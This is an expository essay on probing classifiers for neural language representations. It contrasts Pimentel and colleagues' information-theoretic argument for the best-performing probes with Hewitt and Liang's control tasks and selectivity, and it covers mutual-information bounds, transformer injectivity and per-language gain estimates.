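# Pimentel et al.'s information-theoretic probing and the argument for the most expressive probes

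## Probes and the question of how complex they should be

Probing is a method for finding out what a neural network's internal states contain. A network that processes text turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, an embedding or a representation, and nobody fixes in advance what the numbers stand for. To test whether they hold a word's part of speech, for example, a researcher takes the representations of many words that people have already labeled and trains a second, smaller model, called the probe, to predict the label from the numbers. The network doesn't change while the probe trains, and the probe's score on fresh text counts as evidence about the representations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice in language research to two studies of word vectors from 2015.

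The score depends on the probe as well as on the representation, and researchers have disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. The usual advice was to keep probes simple. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead that researchers should use the best-performing probe, however complex. They also argued that a representation holds no more information about a linguistic property than the sentence it came from. They were replying largely to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, in which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for probes that learn too much on their own.

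### What goes into a probe

Pimentel and colleagues use the word "love" as an example. On its own, it could be a noun or a verb. In "love is blind", the context shows that it is a noun and the subject. In "greed can blind love", it is still a noun but is now the direct object, while "blind" has changed from an adjective to a verb. A part-of-speech probe receives the vector for a single word and has to predict its tag without access to the rest of the sentence. If it tags "blind" correctly in both sentences, the vectors must contain some information about the surrounding words.

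Some word vectors, called contextual representations, depend on the whole sentence, so the two occurrences of "blind" get different vectors. Most of the contextual representations in this debate came from two 2018 systems, ELMo and BERT. ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations*, combines a network that processes the sentence forwards with one that processes it backwards, each two layers deep. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the words to the left and right in every layer.

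A type-level representation, by contrast, gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. ("Type" here means the word as a vocabulary entry; each occurrence in running text is a "token".) Such vectors serve as baselines:

- fastText, the method of Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, learns vectors for short strings of letters and adds them up, so words with a common ending share part of their vectors.
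- A one-hot code has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. It records which word this is and nothing more.
- A random vector, which the researcher draws once for each word type and then leaves alone, also serves only to identify the word.

These baselines do well because most words are not very ambiguous. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained the same simple probe on ELMo, whose vectors depend on context, and on GloVe, another set of type-level vectors. On part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-marked grammar, ELMo's best layer reached 97.26%, only about seven points above GloVe's 90.49%.

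### Linear probes and multilayer perceptrons

The simplest probe in common use is linear. For each tag it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector h, adds a constant, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

softmax(Ah + b)

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer the formula is

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

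where g replaces every negative number with zero. (The constants are left out.) That small step lets the probe find patterns that no weighted sum can capture. Suppose a word is a verb exactly when two numbers in its vector have the same sign. No straight line through the plane of those two numbers separates verbs from the rest, but an MLP with four hidden units can do it. The same flexibility lets an MLP store many arbitrary associations between particular words and particular tags.

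### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy is the most familiar score for a probe. Pimentel and colleagues work instead with quantities from information theory, which measure uncertainty in bits. Write T for the tag and R for the representation. The entropy of T is the average uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the representation:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. To get it, one computes the same sum with the probabilities p(t | r) that hold for a given vector r, then averages over vectors. Mutual information is the difference, the number of bits that knowing R removes on average:

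I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(t | r), however. A probe supplies its own estimates, q(t | r), and its average loss is the cross-entropy:

H_q(T | R) = −average of log₂ q(t | r) over the tags and vectors that actually occur

The cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones:

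KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t | r) log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

KL divergence is never negative, so a probe's cross-entropy never falls below the uncertainty that really remains.

For example, suppose the only tags are noun and verb, and they are equally common, so that H(T) is 1 bit. The representation also takes two equally common values. The first goes with a noun 90% of the time, and the second goes with a verb 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is then −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Now suppose a probe gives the likelier tag a probability of only 0.7. Its cross-entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.64 bits, and the excess of 0.17 bits is the KL divergence. Its accuracy is still 90%, the same as that of a probe with the correct probabilities, so only cross-entropy distinguishes the two probes.

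### Arguments for simple and for complex probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked with image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They kept the probes linear so that the results would reflect the form of the information in a layer as well as its amount. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, but the form of that information improves with depth, so linear probes do better on later layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of the raw file, which holds more information but is useless to a person who needs to run. A probe strong enough to decode the dump would not reveal the difference.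 Liu and colleagues used linear probes on language models for a similar reason, because limited capacity keeps attention on what is *easily* extracted.

A separate worry is that a complex probe may learn the task itself. With enough labeled text, a large enough model will learn part-of-speech tagging from almost any input that identifies the words. Zhang and Bowman (2018) reported evidence of this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, using MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units. An untrained network with random weights came within 3 percentage points of their best language model on part-of-speech tagging. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had been identifying the neighboring words and memorizing which tags went with which combinations.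 Consistent with this explanation, a follow-up test found that the untrained network's states were better than any trained model's for identifying nearby words.

The case for complex probes starts from the fact that a network may store a property non-linearly. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, made their training sets large enough for multilayer classifiers in case the properties were encoded that way. Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers for the same classes the networks were trained to predict. Because the last layer of an image classifier is linear, training encourages the network to make those classes linearly separable. Training a language model to predict words does not encourage it in the same way to separate nouns from verbs.

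When Liu and colleagues replaced their linear probe on ELMo with an MLP, the score for detecting grammatical errors rose from 29.37 to 47.45. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the vectors already contained the information in a form the linear probe could not use, or whether the MLP learned more of the task from its labeled examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For each linguistic task, they built a control task with the same inputs and possible outputs but meaningless labels. A control task has two defining features, which they call structure and randomness. Structure means that the label depends only on the word type, so every occurrence of "love" gets the same label. Randomness means that they drew each type's label independently at random. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew from the 45 tags of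 the Penn Treebank, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in real text. The label of "love" doesn't help predict the label of "hate", so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word from its vector and memorizing its label. The probe's score is also limited because it can only guess the labels of words that were missing from its training data.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang consider a probe good if it scores high on the linguistic task and low on the control task.

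They also built a control for a harder task, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find a word's head, the word it grammatically depends on. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simple probe for this task is bilinear, which means it scores each candidate head by a weighted product of the two words' vectors. The table gives their results on the first layer of ELMo with default settings (1,000 hidden units for the MLPs and no regularization). MLP-1 has one hidden layer and MLP-2 has two.

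| Task | Probe | Task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part of speech, the MLP is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe, but more than twenty points better at memorizing random labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the extra accuracy may come from the probe's own expressiveness. The linear probe also memorizes, getting 71.2% of the random labels right. The choice of probe is less clear for dependency edges. The MLPs are three to five points more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may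 be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, so a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP there.

Shrinking an MLP's hidden layer can also make it more selective. Cutting MLP-1's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left its part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2 and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but at a typical setting it lowered MLP-1's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

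Selectivity can change which representation seems better, as well as which probe. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), which several earlier studies had taken to mean that the first layer represents part of speech better. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to the tag.

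Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation losslessly encodes a sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They take this as a reason to limit probes' expressiveness. Pimentel and colleagues start from much the same observation but argue for using the most expressive probes.

These results are from 2019, on a model of that time, but the main pattern has held up on newer models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and again found linear probes more selective than MLPs on average. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, also use selectivity, to track when language models acquire grammatical and semantic concepts during training. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties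 of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

Selectivity is also hard to interpret in one of Li and Subramani's tasks, predicting a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Linear probes on the early layers of English models were 80 to 100% accurate, yet selectivity stayed close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute this mostly to surface correlations. But selectivity would probably be low here even if the vectors encoded the dictionary form perfectly. A word's dictionary form depends almost entirely on which word it is, so a probe has to learn much of it word by word, as in the control task.

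## Probing as an estimate of mutual information, and the dispute with Hewitt and Liang

Researchers often say that they probe a representation to learn how much it encodes about some property. Pimentel and colleagues take this literally and treat a probe as a way to estimate I(T; R), the mutual information between the property T and the representation R. They judge a probe by how good its estimate is.

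### A lower bound from the probe's loss

A probe's cross-entropy exceeds the conditional entropy H(T | R) by the KL divergence. To see why, write p for the true probabilities and q for the probe's. For any tag t and vector r,

−log₂ p(t | r) = −log₂ q(t | r) − log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

because the two q terms cancel. Averaging both sides over the tags and vectors that actually occur turns the three terms into the conditional entropy, the cross-entropy and the KL divergence:

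H(T | R) = H_q(T | R) − KL(p ‖ q)

Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(T; R) = H(T) − H_q(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

We cannot compute the KL term, since it depends on the unknown true probabilities. But it is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the result too small:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimate a label entropy of 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore hold at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. They cannot hold more than 3.61 bits, so the probe missed at most 0.23 bits of this information.

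Suppose that a weaker probe has a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits, which gives a lower bound of 3.11 bits. Both probes are trained on the same vectors, so the true mutual information is the same, and the 0.27-bit gap between the bounds comes entirely from the weaker probe's extra KL divergence. Both bounds are correct, but 3.38 bits is closer to the true value. A researcher who accepts a higher loss to keep a probe simple will underestimate what the representation contains.

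### Choosing a probe by its held-out loss

Pimentel and colleagues' derivation supports using the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on text it has not seen. This is a narrower claim than their heading, "Bigger Probes are Better", or Belinkov's summary of the argument as advice to use the most complex probe. A large enough probe can memorize its training examples, bringing its training loss close to zero. Subtracting that loss from the label entropy would give nearly 3.61 bits even for random vectors, as long as each occurrence of a word had a different one. The bound depends on the average loss over the whole distribution of text, which can be estimated only on unseen text. Even then, the bound holds only up to sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows.

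Overfitting leads to high loss on new text because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident errors. A probe that gives the correct tag a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, while one that gives it a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen numbers of layers, hidden sizes and dropout rates. They kept the one with the lowest loss on a validation set, regardless of its size, and measured its loss on a separate test set.

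A linear probe can fail this test too. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used linear probes to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions from the internal states of several vision-language models. In every model, at one of the positions tested, the probes were more than 25 percentage points more accurate on the real answers than on random ones. Yet for some models, the probe's held-out cross-entropy exceeded the entropy of the answers. This made the lower bound negative, so the study set it to zero, since mutual information cannot be negative. These probes often picked the right answer, but their probabilities predicted the answers less well than the answers' overall frequencies would have. A low bound may therefore reflect a badly fitted probe, even when the representation is informative.

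### Whether a probe can "just learn the task"

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe's only input is the vector. If it predicts the tags of fresh words better than the tag frequencies alone would allow, the vector must contain information about the tag. Learning the task from the vectors and finding the information in them are, on this view, the same thing. (A footnote concedes that the objection assumes Hewitt and Liang meant "or" to exclude both being true.)

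The dispute depends largely on what it means for a representation to "encode" a property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the control-task paper, Hewitt describes a toy language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network that represents each word with one of two symbols, which do not distinguish R from S. If the representation also identifies the word, a probe can use its labeled examples to memorize which words are R and which are S, and so separate the two. For Hewitt, the distinction then comes from the probe and not the network, just as a camera has not learned image classification because someone can train a network to label its photographs. Measured as mutual information, however, the distinction is already in the representation, because the word determines its part of speech.

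The argument for using the best-performing probe is sound if a researcher wants to know what the vectors contain. But Hewitt and Liang wanted to know which distinctions the network itself had learned to make, and mutual information does not separate those from distinctions that a probe can learn from its labels.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy in information-theoretic terms. They rearrange the same identity to put the probe's loss on the left:

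H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The label entropy is fixed, so a low cross-entropy loss can come from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence. They match high mutual information to a representation rich in knowledge, and low KL divergence to a probe that has learned the task. They conclude that cross-entropy alone is not enough to select a probe.

But a low KL divergence cannot make a representation appear to contain more information than it does, because the divergence is never below zero, and at zero the lower bound equals the true mutual information. Sampling error aside, a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits guarantees at least 3.38 bits of information, however the probe achieved it. The objection also doesn't affect the choice among probes for a single representation. The label entropy and the mutual information are then constant, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy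 also has the lowest KL divergence, which Zhu and Rudzicz themselves say a good probe should have.

The objection does matter for comparisons between representations. Suppose representation A holds 3.40 bits about the tag and its probe misses 0.20 of them, while representation B holds 3.30 bits and its probe misses only 0.05. The estimates are 3.20 for A and 3.25 for B, so the order is wrong. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own comparisons of BERT with simpler baselines. The error in an estimated difference is a difference between two KL terms, so it can have either sign, and they write that they have no remedy. Tuning a separate probe for each representation, as they do, should make both terms small, but it does not make them equal.

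### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that probing needs baselines, but they object to how control tasks provide them. Their first complaint is that giving each word a single label removes all ambiguity and, because the labels are also chosen at random, creates a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language.

They also show that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task optimally. If a word appeared in the training data, the table returns its label from there, and otherwise it returns the most common label. Its accuracy is

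1 − u(1 − m)

where u is the share of test words that were missing from the training data, and m is the share of those whose label is the most common one. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is right for 13% of them, the table scores about 95.7%.

Hewitt and Liang would accept this, since they designed the task so that only memorization could solve it. The lack of ambiguity is a more serious limitation, because a probe on contextual vectors could also memorize which tags go with which combinations of neighboring words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected theirs had done. A control task whose labels depend on one word at a time does not directly measure that ability.

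The last objection is that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorizing, although memorization is part of knowing a language, as in learning words. This is partly mistaken, because selectivity penalizes memorization by the probe rather than by the network. If a network has memorized that "dog" is a noun and stores the fact in an easily readable form, a linear probe can read it without memorizing anything about "dog", and the probe's selectivity will be high. The objection is stronger for properties that vary from word to word with little pattern, such as a word's dictionary form.

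Control tasks can still catch mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could read the answers to simple tasks from the internal states of six language models. On a task about the colors of objects, the correct answer was among the MLP probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in every model. Control probes did as well or better, so the study rejected all six results. There were only about eight colors, so a probe could score well by guessing the common ones whatever its input. The lower bound on mutual information would also have revealed this, because a probe that uses only the label frequencies has a cross-entropy of H(T), which makes the bound zero.

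### Two disputed results

Hewitt and Liang used two examples to argue that a less selective probe can mislead. Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from both examples.

The first example concerns proper nouns, which the Penn Treebank tags as NNP if singular and NNPS if plural. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs on ELMo's first layer and examined their errors by hand. The MLPs were slightly better on many tags, especially at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But they often gave the plural tag to singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." or the company name "Dataproducts". The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that an MLP is expressive enough to detect separately that a word looks plural and that it is a proper noun, and to combine the two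 into a conclusion that the representation does not support.

Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more complex probe is more accurate overall, so the *selective* probe misrepresents ELMo more often. The gap is only a tenth of a percentage point, which is weak support for either probe. The errors are still easy to explain on their view. Tagging "Dataproducts" as plural is a mistake on held-out text, so it raises the probe's loss, and a better probe would make that mistake less often. Neither paper tests whether the MLPs combine the two features as Hewitt and Liang suppose.

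The second example compares ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that applies random weights to the same input vectors. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results.

| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

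Hewitt and Liang use the selectivity figures to argue that the second layer encodes something about part of speech, even though the MLP's accuracy on it is no better than on random weights. Probes on the second layer are less able to memorize a label for each word, so Hewitt and Liang reason that their accuracy must come from something the network learned. For the same reason, they doubt that the first layer represents part of speech better than the second. In the blog post, Hewitt is careful to write that the result "merely reopens the question".

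Pimentel and colleagues see the MLP's failure to separate the second layer from the baseline as a sign that the probe is too weak, and they recommend a more complex one. The linear probe does find a small difference (96.6 against 96.3), but they think this shows only that the information may be more *accessible* in ELMo, since both representations could contain it. A stronger probe might not widen the gap, however, because an excellent one could do equally well on both if the untrained network also preserves the words and their context. The two sides could then agree on how much information each representation holds and still disagree about which one represents part of speech better.

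### Whether selectivity and gain are equivalent

Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove information such as context from the representation. Gain is how much more information the full representation contains than the reduced one. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe, and Belinkov repeats the claim, calling them almost equivalent in theory and experiment.

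To make the two comparable, Zhu and Rudzicz measure selectivity in bits, as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task. If C is the control label, this difference is

[H(C | R) + KL_C] − [H(T | R) + KL_T]

where KL_C and KL_T are the probe's KL divergences on the two tasks. They then assume that the control labels are independent of the representation. H(C | R) becomes a constant, and the error in selectivity, like the error in gain, reduces to a difference between two KL terms (plus a constant).

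The assumption does not fit Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They draw the labels at random, but only once, and every later occurrence of a word keeps its label. If a vector reveals which word it stands for, it also determines the control label. H(C | R) is then zero, and the difference in losses becomes

KL_C − KL_T − H(T | R)

With perfect probes, both KL terms vanish and selectivity in bits is −H(T | R), which is zero or negative. Selectivity is positive only when the probe memorizes the control labels imperfectly, which suits Hewitt and Liang's purpose of measuring the probe's capacity. Gain with perfect probes is the amount of information that the control function removed, which is never negative. The two criteria therefore differ for the powerful probes that Pimentel and colleagues recommend.

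Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it does, it should stay the same when the representation changes. They ran a part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. An MLP's control accuracy fell from 69.6% on the original to 45.7% on the copy, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

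Li and colleagues also tested a method with no separate probe. They train a sequence of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself produces the label. Its selectivity on the trained model was 19.8, lower than that of the MLP (24.4) or the linear probe (40.8). By that measure, it would be the most prone of the three to learning the task by itself. But on the reset model it tagged only 13.1% of words correctly, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP managed 47.9%. Li and colleagues trust the reset model more as a test. Both checks suggest that the linear probe learns less by itself than the MLP does, but they disagree about the new method, which ranks last of the three by selectivity and first on the reset model.

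The experimental evidence for equivalence is weak too. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The table shows the Spearman correlations between rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The last two columns compare each criterion's ranking when measured in accuracy with its ranking when measured in cross-entropy.

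| Language | Selectivity with gain | Selectivity, accuracy with loss | Gain, accuracy with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Zhu and Rudzicz say the two criteria are in high agreement, because the correlations in the first column are about as high as those in the others. But all the correlations are close to zero, which suggests that switching between accuracy and cross-entropy reorders the probes almost completely, whichever criterion one uses.

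The broader trends in Zhu and Rudzicz's results are better evidence that the two criteria partly agree. Both criteria improved with a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and got worse when training stopped too early. Zhu and Rudzicz also found that probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better on both criteria than simpler probes, and that larger probes were not reliably better than these.

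### Selectivity in current research

Researchers still regularly use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. Wang and colleagues subtract control-task scores from all their probe results. When a property depends on two or three consecutive words, they assign the control task's random labels to pairs or triples of words.

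In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapt the idea to a property unrelated to word types. They had language models write out their reasoning step by step, then copied single internal states from that reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B could distinguish the copied states that led to the correct answer from those that did not, with an average score of 0.84 across 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

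States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might only have been detecting a state's position. One control task therefore gives every position a fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang give each word one, and average selectivity against it was 0.22. The other control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. Selectivity against this control was 0.28. Mehrafarin and Konstas call both figures selectivity, but the second resembles Pimentel and colleagues' gain because it measures what a probe can learn from a state beyond its position.

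## What the data-processing inequality implies: representations add no information

A probe's loss shows how much information a representation holds at the least. An upper limit comes from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

In words, applying a function to R cannot increase its information about T. To see why, note that R already determines c(R), so knowing both is no better than knowing R alone. The information in the pair also splits into what c(R) provides and what R adds to it:

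I(T; R) = I(T; c(R)) + I(T; R | c(R))

The last term is the average number of bits of uncertainty that R removes for someone who already knows c(R). It is never negative, so leaving it out gives the inequality. If another function can undo c, the inequality also applies in reverse and the two sides are equal. For example, doubling every number in a vector loses no information, but dropping half the numbers can.

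### From sentences to vectors and back

Pimentel and colleagues apply the inequality to BERT. Write S for a sentence and BERT(S) for the full list of vectors that BERT computes from it. A trained BERT always gives the same vectors for the same sentence, so BERT(S) is a function of S and

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Now suppose that BERT is injective, meaning that no two sentences get the same list of vectors. Each list then belongs to exactly one sentence, so there is an inverse function, BERT⁻¹, that turns the list back into the sentence. Applying the inverse is also a form of processing:

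I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Only the second half of the proof needs injectivity. Without injectivity, BERT could lose information but still could not add any.

BERT's vectors add no information about a sentence's tags beyond what the sentence itself contains, even though BERT learned from a huge amount of text. This is because mutual information measures what an ideal observer could infer, and an observer who already knows exactly how tags depend on sentences doesn't need BERT. A real probe has to learn that dependence from labeled examples, and BERT's vectors may make it much easier to learn.

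The theorem holds for any injective map, trained or untrained. A list of one-hot codes also identifies the sentence, so it contains as much information about syntax as BERT's vectors do.

### What a single vector can identify

A part-of-speech probe takes a single word's vector as input, so the theorem about the whole list of vectors does not determine how much information that vector contains. With one-hot codes, for example, the list identifies the sentence even though each code identifies only one word.

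Pimentel and colleagues therefore make the stronger assumption that every vector is unique to its sentence and position. BERT's vector for "blind" in "greed can blind love" would then determine all four words and the position of "blind", so it would contain as much information about the tag of "blind" as the entire sentence does.

This assumption fails for models that process text only from left to right, such as GPT-2. In these models a word's vector depends on that word and the ones before it, so "love" gets the same vector in "love is blind" and "love is kind". Only the last word's vector could identify the whole sentence. BERT uses the words on both sides, so the assumption could hold for every position.

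If it does hold, any such representation contains as much information about the tag as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would give the same result for all of them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we can learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

The conclusion follows, but it is in tension with the advice to use the best probe available. As probes improve, their estimates for different representations approach the same value. Any difference between the estimates comes from the KL divergence, which Pimentel and colleagues treat as error when they argue for better probes. They call their theorem cynical in a sense, and recommend that researchers study ease of extraction instead.

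### Whether different sentences get different vectors

Pimentel and colleagues consider their assumption mild. Sentences are countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the space of possible vectors is uncountable. If each vector were a random draw from a continuous distribution, the chance of any two coinciding would be zero.

However, a network's vectors are not random draws, so they could coincide even in an uncountable space. One-hot codes also lie in such a space, and a word gets the same code every time it recurs. Countability shows only that distinct vectors are possible, so a proof also has to show that the network produces them. The argument also assumes that the numbers in a vector have unlimited digits, and a footnote sets aside the limited precision of real computers.

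Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, supply a proof for causal decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design of GPT-2 and Llama. They show that different prompts almost surely get different vectors at the last token:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. The network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is too.
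2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane.
3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the prompts. One attention head, for example, can copy the first token on which they differ to the last position.
4. Random initial weights from a continuous distribution therefore avoid a collision with probability one. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
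5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of weights, but it cannot squeeze it into a set with no volume. Training therefore preserves the result.

Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items identical input vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two vectors were 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for a collision. They also found no collisions when they stored the weights of several models at 8-bit or 4-bit precision.

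Rounding the weights still leaves the vectors in higher precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the vectors instead. No vectors collided at 8 bits, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, had already proved that some different inputs get last-token vectors that are arbitrarily close together. In low precision, the model cannot respond to them differently. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem guarantees a distance above zero, but that distance may still be smaller than the rounding error.

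The equal-information result would still nearly hold if a few inputs had the same representation. Such a collision loses information about a property only if the inputs differ in that property, and mutual information is an average over all inputs.

BERT falls outside Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem because it is a bidirectional encoder. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, including Pimentel, 2025) proves injectivity for transformers with random initial weights, again ignoring finite precision. Neither result shows that each individual vector in a trained BERT is unique, although similar smoothness arguments make this plausible.

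### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues' main control functions remove context. They first map a vector back to its word type W, then look up a type-level vector e(W) for that word, such as its fastText vector. By the data-processing inequality,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; W) ≥ I(T; e(W))

so no type-level vector can hold more information about the tag than the contextual vector, provided that the contextual vector identifies its word. In practice nobody has to learn the first step, because the researcher can see which word it is.

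The gain is the information that the control function removes:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

This equals I(T; R | c(R)), so the true gain is never negative. If every vector identifies its sentence and the control keeps only the word, the gain measures how much the context reveals about a word's tag once we know the word, which is also a fact about language.

To estimate the gain, Pimentel and colleagues train one probe on the contextual vectors and another on the control vectors, then subtract the first cross-entropy from the second. Each cross-entropy is too high by its probe's KL divergence, so

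estimated gain = G + KL_c − KL_R

where KL_c belongs to the control probe and KL_R to the contextual probe. The estimate is negative whenever KL_R exceeds KL_c by more than G, which wrongly suggests that removing context adds information.

### The eleven-language experiment

Pimentel and colleagues estimated gains for multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many languages, using MLP probes. The probes predicted part-of-speech tags and dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, such as subject or object. To predict a dependency label, the probe received the vectors of both words. The "one-hot" control gave each word type its own vector, initialized randomly and trained with the probe.

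The table shows the estimated gains as percentages of the label entropy H(T).

| Language | Training words (part of speech) | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency, over fastText | Dependency, over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −2.0 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 19.0 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 13.1 |
| English | 203,762 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
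| Finnish | 162,584 | −2.0 | 17.1 | 2.2 | 26.0 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 8.8 | 27.0 | 8.7 | 26.4 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −3.5 | 31.4 | 1.6 | 33.7 |
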